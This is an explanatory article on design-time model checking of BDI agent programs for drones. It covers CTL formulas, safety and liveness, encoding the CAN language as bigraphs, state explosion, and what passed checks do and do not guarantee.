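# Formal verification of autonomous agents at design time: what temporal-logic checks can and cannot guarantee

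## What a design-time check is, and the logic it uses

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to circuits and communication protocols for decades, and researchers have since applied it to autonomous agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to carry out tasks people give them. Much of this work happens at design time, before the agent is deployed, when its makers can still change it easily. The designer builds a mathematical model of the agent and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. A program called a model checker then determines whether every possible run of the model meets the requirement, and if one doesn't, returns that run.

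*Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a drone that retrieves objects such as packages. The drone is a BDI agent, whose program works with beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what people ask it to bring about) and intentions (tasks it has started but not finished). It has a single task, retrieval, and five plans for it. In three of them, the drone takes off and flies to the destination, each time by a different path, and gives up if the engine or a sensor malfunctions. In the fourth, it returns to base after a sensor malfunction. In the fifth, it responds to an engine malfunction by activating its parking mode and sending its GPS position.

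Before this drone flies, its designers can know how the program responds to every order of events that the model allows. They might find, for instance, a sequence that leaves the drone with a fault and no applicable plan, or with a finished task that it never clears. They cannot know whether a given delivery will succeed, because the design contains no figures on how often engines fail. For the retrieval design, Archibald and colleagues generated a graph of 644 states, with 922 steps between them, and verified that the agent removes the retrieval task after completing it successfully, "regardless of any malfunction".

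### Some runs and all runs

People usually find out what a program does by running it. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs, and simulation runs a model of it. In both cases, the tester's time limits the number of runs.

A second design in the same paper succeeds in some runs but not all. A drone monitors dust and takes aerial photographs, for example after a volcanic eruption, and the two jobs are branches of one task whose steps can interleave. On the dust branch, it collects a sample, analyses it and sends back the result. On the photo branch, it focuses the camera, saves the shots and compresses them. The model checker found a run in which the agent fails at the task and then drops it. Archibald and colleagues traced the failure to storage space. The drone has to send back the dust results before it saves the shots, because sending them frees the storage the shots need.

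Six actions in two fixed sequences of three can interleave in twenty ways, and only four put the sending before the saving. A tester who shuffled the order at random would hit the fault almost at once, but a simulator that always finished the dust branch before starting the camera branch would never hit it, however many times it ran. A careful programmer might have spotted this fault by reading the plans. The model checker found it from the graph alone, without relying on luck or insight.

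Design-time checking also differs from monitoring, in which a program observes the agent during operation and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. A monitor has the large advantage of observing the real drone, including whatever the model left out. But it covers only one run, up to the present moment, and the drone is already in the air by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

"All runs" here means all runs of the model. If the model leaves out wind, even an exhaustive search can't show how the agent behaves in wind. How to model the environment is a separate problem. In a companion paper, *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues observe that most verification of BDI agents covers only a subset of the environments an agent could meet, while safety requires an assessment in all circumstances.

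### States, steps and paths

A model checker searches a graph called a transition system. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which brought temporal logic into program verification, defined such a system as a set of states, a relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. A state may have several successors because the designer often cannot tell which event will come next. For the retrieval drone, a state consists of the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans at one moment of its execution.

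Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, label each state with the basic facts true in it, such as "the drone is flying". They also require every state to have at least one successor. A path is then an endless sequence of states in which each is a possible successor of the one before. Real runs often stop, so the usual convention, which Alpern and Schneider (1985) adopt in *Defining Liveness*, is to repeat the final state forever. If a run ends with the drone parked, for example, the drone is parked in every later state of the path.

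Four operators describe what happens along a single path. Here f and g stand for any facts about a state.

- **X f** ("next"): f holds in the next state. "The drone has just accepted the task, and in the next state it is flying."
- **F f** ("eventually"): f holds now or in some later state. "The drone eventually lands."
- **G f** ("always"): f holds now and in every later state. "The drone is always inside its permitted zone."
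- **f U g** ("until"): g holds at some point, and f holds in every state before that point. "The drone keeps its cargo hatch shut until it has landed."

"Next" (X) does not always mean after the agent's next action, because one step in the graph can be smaller than one action. The drone models of Archibald and colleagues contain intermediate states, for example while the agent compares a plan's conditions with its beliefs, and X refers to the next of these states.

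Since many paths can leave one state, a formula also needs a path quantifier. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982; presented in 1981) proposed computation tree logic (CTL), which combines path quantifiers with temporal operators. In CTL, every temporal operator comes directly after an A or an E. Other logics don't require this. The formula that Archibald and colleagues checked for the retrieval drone has a single A at the front, followed by an F and an X, so it describes each path as a whole.

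A toy model of a delivery drone with four states is small enough to check by hand. In *ready* the drone is on the ground with a task, in *flying* it is under way, in *fault* a sensor has failed, and in *done* the task has ended in delivery or safe recovery. *Ready* leads only to *flying*, *flying* leads to *done* or *fault*, and *done* leads only to itself. The designer is considering two responses to a fault. In the retry design, the drone resets the sensor and carries on, so *fault* leads back to *flying*. In the return design, it goes home, so *fault* leads to *done*. The verdicts below are for the initial state, *ready*.

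| Formula | Meaning for the drone | Retry design | Return design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX flying | Whatever the next step, the drone is then flying | true | true |
| EF fault | Some run reaches a fault | true | true |
| A[¬done U flying] | Every run includes a flight, and the task is not over before it | true | true |
| AG(done → AX done) | A task that is over stays over | true | true |
| AG EF done | At every point of every run, some way of finishing remains | true | true |
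| AF done | Every run finishes | false | true |
| EG ¬done | Some run goes on for ever without finishing | true | false |
| AG(fault → AF done) | After any fault, every continuation finishes | false | true |

The return design has only two paths, one with a fault and one without, and both reach *done*. The retry design has infinitely many paths, and all but one reach *done* after a finite number of faults, possibly zero. On the remaining path, the sensor fails after every reset, so the drone never reaches *done*, and that one path is enough to make AF done false.

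A designer may well object that no sensor behaves like that. Fairness assumptions address this by excluding endless runs of this kind, and adding probabilities to the model is another option, but the designer has to justify either addition.

The table also shows that the choice between E and A can change the result. EF done is true of the retry design, and so is the stronger AG EF done, because a drone with a fault can always still reach its destination. Neither formula implies that it will. If a designer wrote E where the requirement needed A, the design would pass even though the drone might never arrive.

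### How a model checker reaches its verdict

A program can decide AF *done* without listing the infinitely many paths, because the number of states is finite. An endless path must eventually return to a state it has already visited. So if some endless path avoids *done*, there is also one that runs from the initial state to a cycle and repeats that cycle forever, avoiding *done* throughout. The program therefore only has to search for a cycle that can be reached and repeated without passing through *done*.

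Clarke and colleagues do this with a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before backing up and trying another. If *done* holds at a new state, the procedure labels the state "AF done" and goes back. Otherwise it visits the successors one by one. The state gets the label if all of them have it, and fails as soon as one does not. If the search reaches a state that it has already visited but not labelled, "AF done" is false there, because either the state lies on the current route and completes a cycle that avoids *done*, or an earlier search from it has already failed.

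On the retry design, the search goes from *ready* to *flying*. Suppose it tries *fault* next. *Fault* is not *done*, so the search moves to its only successor, *flying*, which is already visited but unlabelled. *Fault* therefore fails, and so do *flying* and then *ready*. The counterexample is the current path plus the step that closed the cycle, which gives *ready*, *flying*, *fault*, *flying*, *fault*, and so on forever. A tool can print this as a short opening stretch plus a loop, and the designer can see that the recovery plan returns the drone to the situation in which the fault arose.

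On the return design, the same search reaches *done* from *fault* and labels *done*, then *fault*. It backs up to *flying*, finds that the other successor of *flying* already has the label, and ends with all four states labelled. There is no counterexample to print, so the designer gets only the verdict "true".

A drone stuck without a plan fails the formula for the same reason as one that retries for ever. If the designer had written no plan for a sensor fault, *fault* would be a dead end, with no successor. Under the convention of repeating the final state, it would become a cycle of length one, and the counterexample would be ready, flying, fault, fault, fault, and so on.

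Other formulas need different searches. For EF done, the program can start from the *done* states and work backwards, labelling every state from which *done* is reachable. To check AG ¬collision, meaning a collision never happens, it looks for a path from the initial state to a collision. Any such path is a finite counterexample, because nothing after the collision can undo the violation. For nested formulas such as AG(fault → AF done), the program first labels the states where the innermost part holds, then works outwards.

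Each search visits each state and follows each step at most once. Clarke and colleagues proved that the total time to check a CTL formula grows in proportion to the formula's length multiplied by the combined number of states and steps. The worst case is much harder for logics that describe whole paths, which is one reason they preferred CTL, though the difference is barely noticeable on small graphs. In 1986 they reported checking machines with several hundred states in seconds, and thought the method useful for up to a few thousand states. Archibald and colleagues checked the retrieval drone's 644 states in 0.002 seconds on a laptop, but generating the graph took almost 80 seconds. For a design of this size, almost all the time is spent turning the agent's program into the transition system, and this is arguably also where most errors could occur.

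### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), published in the same year as Pnueli's paper, extended an existing proof method to programs with several processes running at once. In a later note, Lamport recalls that the paper introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness", which he took from the theory of Petri nets, where they have formally different meanings. He describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. In the popular version, a safety property means that something bad does not happen, and a liveness property means that something good does.

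Alpern and Schneider gave an exact definition of liveness alongside one of safety. They treat a property as the set P of infinite state sequences, or runs, that have it.

- P is a **safety property** if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue. In symbols: for every run σ not in P there is a number i such that, for every endless sequence β, the first i states of σ followed by β are not in P.
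- P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning can still turn out well. In symbols: for every finite sequence α there is an endless sequence β such that α followed by β is in P.

"The drone never leaves its permitted zone" is a safety property, because once the drone leaves the zone, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually lands" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has been circling, it could still land. Many requirements combine the two. "The hatch stays shut until the drone has landed" has a safety part (the hatch never opens before landing) and a liveness part (the drone does land). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way.

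The two kinds also need different proofs. Proving a safety property requires a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Proving a liveness property requires a quantity that counts down. Pnueli states the rule with natural numbers, assigning one to each state so that every step either reaches the goal or lowers the number by one. In the return design, assigning 3 to *ready*, 2 to *flying* and 1 to *fault* satisfies the rule. No such numbering exists for the retry design, because the number would have to fall both from *flying* to *fault* and from *fault* back to *flying*.

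A delivery drone's agent should eventually remove finished tasks and recover after a malfunction. In ordinary speech both are safety requirements, especially the second, but in the technical sense they are liveness properties. They have the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", called a response property, which Alpern and Schneider classify as liveness provided the reaction is possible at all. The distinction matters because it changes what a passed check guarantees.

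"Eventually" sets no deadline. Pnueli separated whether a system responds from how quickly it responds, and dealt only with the first question. A pass on a finite model does limit the number of steps if the check covers every infinite path, with no fairness assumption to exclude any. Under those conditions, a run of the 644-state retrieval model cannot go more than 644 steps without completing and removing its task, because a longer delay would repeat a state and create a loop in which that never happens. But these steps are transitions in a graph and have no duration, so a drone that takes an hour to react to an engine failure can still satisfy "the agent eventually recovers."

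The other difference concerns evidence from flights. Suppose a drone reports a sensor fault and then hovers for two hours, until the log ends. The log doesn't contradict "the agent eventually recovers", because the drone could have recovered a second later. Even a log that ends in a crash refutes the requirement only if we also assume that the wreck will do nothing further. A finite log alone can never refute a liveness property, so a monitor, which only ever has a finite log, can't justify an alarm about one from that log alone. If the designer replaces "eventually" with "within thirty seconds", and the model or the log tracks time, the requirement becomes a safety property, which is violated as soon as thirty seconds pass without recovery. Without the deadline, a refutation has to come from a model, where a finite loop can represent an endless failure.

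## Turning the agent's program into a model

The designer of a drone agent starts with a program, which is a list of plans, and needs a graph of everything that program can do. Building the graph requires exact rules for which plan an agent picks, what it does when a step fails, and when it gives up on a task.

### How a BDI agent runs

BDI languages differ in detail but share a basic cycle. An event arrives, such as a request to fetch a package. The agent collects the plans its programmer wrote for this event, called the relevant plans, and picks one whose condition holds according to its beliefs. It takes on that plan's steps as an intention, keeps the other relevant plans as backups, and works through the steps. A step can itself be an event, and the agent then chooses a plan for it in the same way, much as a program calls a subroutine. The agent drops an intention when it has no steps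 left, or when the next step can't be taken and there is no usable backup.

*CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023) breaks this cycle into three choices: which pending event to take up, which plan to use for it, and which intention to advance next. Wherever the language leaves a choice open, the graph must have a branch for every option.

The drone models use the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which extends AgentSpeak, an older BDI language, with persistent goals, concurrent steps within a plan, and recovery from failure. A CAN plan has the form e : φ ← P, meaning "for event e, if condition φ follows from the beliefs, do P". The pair ⟨B, P⟩ is an agent with beliefs B and remaining program P. An arrow → marks one step, ↛ means no step is possible, and nil is the empty program. Archibald and colleagues give the rules for these steps, four of which cover most of the agent's cycle.

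- Collecting plans: ⟨B, e⟩ → ⟨B, e:(Δ)⟩, where Δ is the set of all plans for e.
- Choosing a plan: if Δ contains φ : P, and φ follows from B, then ⟨B, e:(Δ)⟩ → ⟨B, P ▷ e:(Δ without φ : P)⟩. The symbol ▷ separates what the agent is doing from what it can fall back on.
- Recovering from failure: if P₁ is not nil, ⟨B, P₁⟩ ↛, and ⟨B, P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, P₂′⟩, then ⟨B, P₁ ▷ P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, P₂′⟩. In words, if the current program is stuck and the backup can take a step, the agent abandons the first and takes that step.
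- Dropping an intention: if P is one of the agent's intentions Γ, and ⟨B, P⟩ ↛, then ⟨E, B, Γ⟩ ⇒ ⟨E, B, Γ without P⟩. Here E is the set of events still waiting, and the double arrow marks a step of the whole agent.

Archibald and colleagues illustrate the rules with an agent that has to travel to a conference. It believes that it owns a car, that the venue is within driving distance, that the budget allows a flight, and that a flight is available. One plan is to start the car and drive, and the other is to book a flight, board it and go on to the venue. Starting the car requires the belief that the car works, which the agent lacks. The program then changes as follows.

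1. travel → travel:(driving plan, flight plan)
2. → start car; drive ▷ travel:(flight plan)
3. → book flight; get on board; go to venue ▷ travel:(no plans left)
4. → nil; get on board; go to venue ▷ travel:(no plans left)

The graph branches at the second step because both conditions hold, so the agent could also have chosen the flight there. At the third step, "start car" is stuck, and the agent recovers by choosing the flight plan. At the fourth, it books the flight and adds "flight booked" to its beliefs.

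In these rules, an action fails only if the agent doesn't believe its precondition. Once an action starts, it always finishes and has its listed effects, so the model excludes cases such as an engine that starts and then dies. Recovery doesn't undo what the abandoned plan has already done, and the agent won't return to the driving plan for this event even if it later learns that the car works. To make the agent keep trying a plan P, a programmer has to use a goal, written goal(s, P, f), which stops only when the agent believes the success condition s or the failure condition f.

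The retrieval drone handles malfunctions with the same mechanism. Each of its flight plans contains a goal to reach the destination, with "sensor or engine malfunction" as the failure condition. When the agent believes the engine has failed, the goal turns into a test that can never succeed, and the flight plan is stuck. The other two flight plans require a working sensor and engine, so they don't apply. The emergency plan for an engine malfunction does apply, and the agent takes it from the backups.

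### Translating the program or running it

A designer can obtain the graph in several ways. One of the earliest was to translate the agent's program into a language that an existing model checker accepts. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes an automatic translation from AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Spin needs a finite model, so the user sets limits on how many beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages an agent can hold at once. If an agent exceeds the limit on intentions, the check stops with an error. This is the right behaviour because silently cutting off runs could produce a false pass.

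The translation also fixes choices that an abstract BDI language leaves open. The agent tries plans in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first that applies. It advances its intentions in turn, unless the user supplies another scheduler, and discards an event if no plan applies. The main advantage of this approach is Spin's speed. Archibald and colleagues object that nobody proved the translation correct, and that AgentSpeak lacks features such as persistent goals.

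A model checker can also explore the program as it executes, without a separate model. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs by running them on a special virtual machine. Wherever the program could continue in several ways, it tries one, then backs up and tries the others. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents Agent Java PathFinder, which is built on Java PathFinder, and a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages such as Gwendolen. The tool executes the interpreter and the agent's program together, so the state graph comes from the code.

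Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point to Gwendolen and Agent Java PathFinder for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. They value the combination because Agent Java PathFinder checks the agent's actual code before it runs, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down. Their paper proposes an architecture but reports no verification results, so it is evidence of continued interest in the method, not of how well it works at a nuclear site.

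Even here, part of the model is written by hand. Dennis and colleagues note that a robot's program needs an environment to run in during the check, and that someone has to write an abstraction of the real one in Java. The tool therefore checks the agent's actual decisions only in that abstract environment.

A verification result may also depend on how the interpreter chooses between plans. Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025) point out in *CAN-Verify* that Gwendolen selects only the first applicable plan, while the semantics of BDI languages usually allow any of them. Suppose a drone has two applicable recovery plans, and the second contains a mistake. A check that always takes the first plan would pass. This is accurate if the drone will fly with Gwendolen, and a warning about the second plan would describe a run that can't happen. But the result may no longer hold if the designer moves the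 plans to another interpreter or reorders them.

A model that allows any applicable plan has more runs than one that always takes the first. If a requirement holds on all of those runs, it also holds for an interpreter that always takes the first plan, provided that the interpreter otherwise follows the same rules. A requirement that holds for that interpreter may still fail in the larger model. Some counterexamples will therefore be irrelevant to the actual drone, and the designer has to sort them out by hand.

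### Encoding the language itself

Archibald and colleagues modelled CAN's rules directly, with every choice left open. They used Robin Milner's bigraphs, which are diagrams of shapes that can be nested and linked. The agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans each get a separate region, and links connect an event to the plans for it. A reaction rule replaces one pattern with another wherever the first occurs in the diagram. A program called BigraphER applies the rules repeatedly until no new diagrams appear. The diagrams are the states of the graph, and each replacement is a step between them. BigraphER then exports the graph to the model checker PRISM.

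One CAN step usually takes several replacements. To execute an action, the model first starts a check of the precondition, then compares the required beliefs with the agent's beliefs one at a time, marks the action as possible, and finally adds and deletes beliefs. Priorities between the rules prevent anything else from interrupting this sequence, so no other task runs with half-updated beliefs.

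This approach covers the full language, including persistent goals and concurrency, and makes the model independent of any particular interpreter. But bigraphs are so general that even comparing two sets of beliefs requires extra rules. Archibald and colleagues also report that rule priorities make it hard to know when each rule can apply, which can lead to subtle bugs.

The CAN-verify tool automates the whole process for programmers who don't know bigraphs or temporal logic. It checks for mistakes such as an event with no plan, translates the program, generates the graph and runs PRISM. Users can write requirements in English if they match a template exactly. For example, the tool turns "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds" into A[F at_work]. The templates concern what the agent believes. Users can also list several sets of starting beliefs to check in a single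 run. In Xu and colleagues' example, a commuter agent begins with a car, without a car, or without a car during a bus strike. Checking all three helps avoid the misleading pass that can result from checking only the starting situation the programmer had in mind.

### What the faithfulness theorem establishes

If a designer checks bigraphs in order to learn about CAN, the two have to match. Archibald and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. Write C for a configuration of a CAN agent, consisting of its waiting events, beliefs and intentions, and ⟦C⟧ for the bigraph that represents it. The theorem is:

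If C ⇒ C′ in CAN, then some finite sequence of one or more reactions leads from ⟦C⟧ to ⟦C′⟧.

The proof covers the CAN rules in eighteen lemmas. For example, it shows that the belief check for an action must end, because each replacement leaves fewer beliefs to compare, and that the resulting beliefs are the ones the CAN rule prescribes.

Each CAN step has a match in the model, so every complete CAN run has a counterpart there. A passing check depends on this direction of the correspondence. If a requirement holds on all runs of the model, no CAN run can violate it, as long as the formula doesn't depend on the intermediate states that the encoding adds.

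A counterexample found in the model applies to the agent's program only if CAN also allows the failing run. Archibald and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a faithful encoding, which permits extra intermediate states but no extra branching, and they argue for it rule by rule. However, their rules seem to break it when a plan has two concurrent branches and one of them is stuck. The CAN rules, as printed, let the other branch continue, and it may change a belief and so free the stuck one. In the bigraph version, the whole plan fails as soon as either branch does, so the model can abandon a task that CAN would continue.

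The theorem still holds despite this, because every CAN step still has its match. If a requirement about all runs passes the check, that result also holds. Counterexamples are less reliable. For instance, the dust-and-photo drone's failed run arose from two concurrent branches competing for storage. Before redesigning the agent, a designer would want to know whether the stuck branch could have waited until the storage was free.

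The theorem relates two mathematical descriptions, so it doesn't establish that the interpreter deployed on the drone follows CAN, or that BigraphER has no bugs. If the interpreter picks plans or recovers from failure differently, a property verified on the bigraph model may not hold for the deployed agent. Agent Java PathFinder has the opposite weakness because it checks an implementation. Archibald and colleagues observe that this shows how the system will operate, which may not be how it should operate under the language's semantics.

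### Gaps that the modelling exposed

BigraphER can only execute complete rules, and while writing them Archibald and colleagues found several places where CAN was unclear or lacked something needed for verification.

Two published definitions of CAN disagree about recovery. In the 2006 version, by Sardina, de Silva and Padgham, a stuck program gives way to its backups in one step, and the agent chooses among them in a later one:

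if P₁ is not nil and ⟨B, P₁⟩ ↛, then ⟨B, P₁ ▷ P₂⟩ → ⟨B, P₂⟩.

The 2011 version, by Sardina and Padgham, is the recovery rule given earlier, in which the backup plan must take its first step at the moment the agent abandons the failed one. The older rule leaves a gap between the two, during which the agent's beliefs can change. Suppose a drone abandons its flight because of a sensor fault, and its engine fails immediately afterwards. Under the older rule, the agent might learn of the engine fault before it chooses a recovery plan, and could then park instead of heading for base. Under the newer rule, it has already committed to flying home. Archibald and colleagues don't think it is clear which version is better in practice. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) keeps the 2011 rule in its extension of CAN to uncertain beliefs.

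The recovery rule also assumes that an agent can tell at once whether a program is able to take a step, but a real program has to try the step to find out. The bigraph model therefore attempts the step. If the attempt fails, the model adds an explicit failure marker to the diagram and passes it upwards until it reaches a point with a backup plan.

CAN drops an intention that can't take a step, whether its program has finished or is stuck for good. Nothing in the agent's state afterwards records which of the two happened, so an agent that gives up every time would pass a check that only requires the drone's task to disappear eventually. Archibald and colleagues split the removal rule in two, one for success and one for failure, so that designers can require removal after success.

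This isn't enough when the agent has more than one intention, because CAN intentions have no names. If two tasks are under way and one vanishes, a formula can't refer to the one that vanished. Archibald and colleagues built a second version of the dust-and-photo drone, with the two jobs as separate intentions. They generated its graph but list no verification time, because they had no way to state the requirement. Their related paper, *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), attaches identifiers to events and keeps the link between an event and the intention that serves it.

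### Why the number of states grows so fast

Every route is subject to state explosion, in which a small addition to the agent can multiply the size of the graph. Concurrent tasks are a common cause. If two tasks have three steps each, then at any moment each task has completed zero, one, two or three steps, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. A third task of the same length raises the total to 64. In general, k tasks of n steps each have (n + 1)ᵏ combinations.

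The number of possible orders grows even faster, from 20 for two tasks to 1,680 for three and 369,600 for four. A graph is far more compact than a list of runs because many orders pass through the same combinations of progress, but it still grows exponentially. Beliefs can multiply its size further, since ten independent yes-or-no beliefs have 1,024 possible settings, and in the worst case each setting can occur with every combination.

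Dennis and colleagues measured this growth on simulated auctions and on a protocol agents use to hand out tasks, and found that the number of states rose exponentially as they added agents. They also repeated an older test in which one robot collects rubbish from a five-by-five grid on Mars and another incinerates it. The table compares their figures with those for a single agent that picks up a block, from *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, and with those for the drone models of Archibald and colleagues. The drone times cover only generating the graph.

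| Model | Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rubbish-clearing robots | Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Two rubbish-clearing robots | Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Two rubbish-clearing robots | Agent Java PathFinder | 23,655 | 9 hours |
| One agent picking up a block | Java PathFinder | 11,080 | 7 minutes |
| One agent picking up a block | Agent Java PathFinder | 11 | 4 seconds |
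| Patrolling drone | BigraphER | 239 | 7 seconds |
| Dust and photos, one intention | BigraphER | 731 | 20 seconds |
| Dust and photos, two intentions | BigraphER | 856 | 15 seconds |
| Retrieval drone | BigraphER | 644 | 80 seconds |

The number of states doesn't reliably predict how long a check will take when the tools differ. On the robots, Spin checked a translation of the code at about 5,000 states a second, while Agent Java PathFinder checked the code itself and took more than a second per state. Dennis and colleagues explain that the virtual machine must process many low-level Java instructions for a single step in their graph. These measurements are old, and Java PathFinder was already getting faster at the time, so the ratio matters more than the absolute times.

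BigraphER's running times don't follow the number of states. The retrieval drone has fewer states than either dust-and-photo design but took at least about four times as long. Archibald and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of shapes in its diagrams. The tool has to search each diagram for every place where a rule could apply, and an agent with a big plan library has big diagrams. They also report that a newer matching method made this search more than a hundred times faster on problems from other fields.

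### What abstraction saves and hides

The two rows for the block-lifting agent show how much a designer can gain by recording fewer states. Java PathFinder stores states that arise inside the interpreter, most of which are irrelevant to the agent's programmer. Agent Java PathFinder treats long stretches of the interpreter's code as indivisible and records a state only after a complete reasoning cycle, which reduced the number of states from 11,080 to 11.

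Bordini and colleagues warn that users must then make sure their requirements don't depend on changes within a cycle. If a belief appears and disappears before the cycle ends, no recorded state includes it, and a check that the agent never holds it will pass. A designer who suspects this can record states more often for that requirement and see whether the result changes.

Other abstractions simplify the content of the states. A model could store the drone's battery charge as "low" or "not low" instead of a percentage, which replaces 101 values with two. The simplified battery may then go from full to low in a single step, which adds runs that the real battery cannot produce. These extra runs can cause false alarms when checking a requirement such as "the drone never takes off with a low battery". But if the model includes every real run and none of its runs violates the requirement, no real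 run does either. An abstraction that removes real runs is more dangerous, because one of the missing runs may violate the requirement.

A designer can also use slicing, which deletes the parts of a program that do not affect the requirement. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues developed a version for AgentSpeak that leaves the verification result for the chosen requirement unchanged, though a different requirement needs a different slice. Such methods are still needed. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes verifying intelligent agents as often computationally infeasible because of state explosion, and presents a tool that lets non-experts simplify the states.

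*TraceFix* (2026) reports more recent model-checking figures for models that contain little besides coordination. These models describe protocols between several agents in the specification language TLA+. They consist of agents, locks, counters and message channels, with none of the belief and plan machinery of a BDI language. The smallest had 30 states, and the largest, for seven agents with 17 channels and six locks, had 7.7 million. Every check finished within a minute, and the median time was less than a second.

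The paper's conclusion that verification time does not track the number of states is too strong as a general rule, because an exhaustive search has to visit every reachable state, and a few more agents or channels could multiply their number by another thousand. The figures show that millions of states are manageable if each one is small, but not that a BDI drone with the same number of states would be as quick to check.

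The 2025 tool paper for CAN agents gives no timings, but CAN-verify lets the designer set a maximum number of states. If generation stops at that limit, the graph is incomplete, and a passed check covers only the part the tool built. The designer can detect this by comparing the number of states in the graph with the limit, and by raising the limit until the number of states stops growing.

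## Writing the requirement: finished tasks removed, malfunctions handled

A formula can refer only to facts that the graph's states record. In the drone models, these facts are patterns, such as a task with no steps left. A pattern holds in a state if it occurs anywhere in that state's diagram. Archibald and colleagues found that the most useful patterns were often fragments of what a reaction rule leaves behind, because they show that a particular operation has just happened. They designed the drones to demonstrate CAN's persistent goals, concurrent steps and recovery from failure.

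### A patrol that never ends

The patrolling drone watches an area for objects of interest. When its battery runs low, it requests a charge, waits and charges. In harsh weather it activates its parking mode. After either interruption it resumes its patrol. The programmer gets this behaviour by nesting two goals. The inner goal ends when the agent believes that the battery is low or the weather is harsh. The outer goal has "false" as both its success condition and its failure condition, so it can never end.

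The requirement A[G F φ₁] holds, where φ₁ is true in a state if the agent is pursuing the outer patrol goal. The formula means that on every run, at every point, the agent is pursuing that goal now or will be later. F φ₁ alone would be true if the agent took up the goal once and then abandoned it. Adding G requires F φ₁ to be true at every point, so the agent has to keep coming back to the goal forever.

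This pass confirms only that the bigraph model implements persistent goals properly, which matters to the people who built the model. The pattern φ₁ doesn't specify what is happening inside the goal, so it matches a drone that is flying, charging or parked. Under CAN's rules, a goal with two false conditions restarts whenever its program finishes or gets stuck, so the formula would hold even if the drone could never carry out its patrol action. Checking that the drone keeps watching the area requires a formula about the action itself, such as A[G F patrolling]. That formula could well fail. For example, if parking leaves the belief in harsh weather unchanged, the drone might park again each time the goal restarts.

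### Success followed by removal

For the drone that collects dust and takes photographs, a designer might start with the requirement "the agent eventually removes the task". The obvious formula is A[F φ₄], where φ₄ means that the agent has no intentions. Checking this formula proves nothing, for two reasons.

The formula is true before the drone has done anything, because F includes the present moment and the agent starts with no intentions, while the request is still among its desires. Even if the formula required the task to appear first, an agent that always gave up would pass, because CAN drops stuck tasks as well as finished ones. Archibald and colleagues distinguish between completing an intention, which means only that the agent has dropped it, and achieving it.

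They define two more patterns to separate these cases. φ₂ holds when an intention's program is empty because the agent has carried out all of it, and φ₃ holds when an intention has failed and no backup plan can rescue it. The requirement becomes

A[F(φ₂ ∧ X φ₄)].

The formula means that on every run, the task at some point finishes successfully and the agent has no tasks in the very next state.

The dust-and-photo drone fails this check. Archibald and colleagues then checked E[F(φ₃ ∧ X φ₄)], "on some run, the task fails and the agent then drops it", and found it true. They needed the second check because the first would also fail if some run looped forever without the task finishing or failing. The second result shows that outright failure is possible. It happens because the photographs and the unsent dust results compete for storage.

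The retrieval drone passes the formula that the dust-and-photo drone fails. The table gives the results for all designs. To run the checks, Archibald and colleagues exported each graph to PRISM with equal probabilities on all transitions.

| Design | Formula | Result | States | Transitions | Time to build (s) | Time to check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | A[G F φ₁] | holds | 239 | 287 | 7.30 | 0.081 |
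| Dust and photos as one task | A[F(φ₂ ∧ X φ₄)] | fails | 731 | 879 | 20.47 | 0.01 |
| Dust and photos as two tasks | none | not checked | 856 | 1,074 | 15.11 | – |
| Retrieval | A[F(φ₂ ∧ X φ₄)] | holds | 644 | 922 | 79.98 | 0.002 |

### The trouble with "next"

Archibald and colleagues warn that some formulas may need changes because X can refer to an internal state between two actions. They report that the formulas for the dust-and-photo and retrieval drones did not need changes.

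In the proof that the model follows CAN, removing a finished task takes two reactions. The agent first tries to continue the empty program, then deletes the task. If the exported graph showed both reactions, the state after φ₂ would still contain the task, and the formula would fail for a correct agent. A designer with a single task can avoid this problem by writing A[F(φ₂ ∧ F φ₄)], which allows any number of internal steps between success and removal.

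False alarms of this kind at least produce a counterexample that someone will look at, but X can also cause a misleading pass. Suppose a designer wants to forbid the drone from taking off straight after a fault and writes AG(fault → AX ¬taking_off). If the state after a fault is always an internal comparison of beliefs, the formula holds even when the agent's next action is to take off.

### What the retrieval drone's pass means

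Archibald and colleagues require that a retrieval task be removed after it is completed successfully, whatever malfunctions occur. A run in which a sensor fails during the flight helps show what "successful" covers.

1. The request arrives. The agent collects its five plans, picks the one that uses the first flight path, and keeps the other four as backups.
2. The drone takes off, and the agent adopts the goal of reaching the destination.
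3. The agent comes to believe that a sensor has failed. The goal fails, and the flight plan is stuck.
4. Of the four backups, only the plan for a sensor fault applies, and the agent takes it.
5. The drone returns to base. The plan has no further steps, so the program is empty and φ₂ holds.
6. The agent removes the task, and φ₄ holds.

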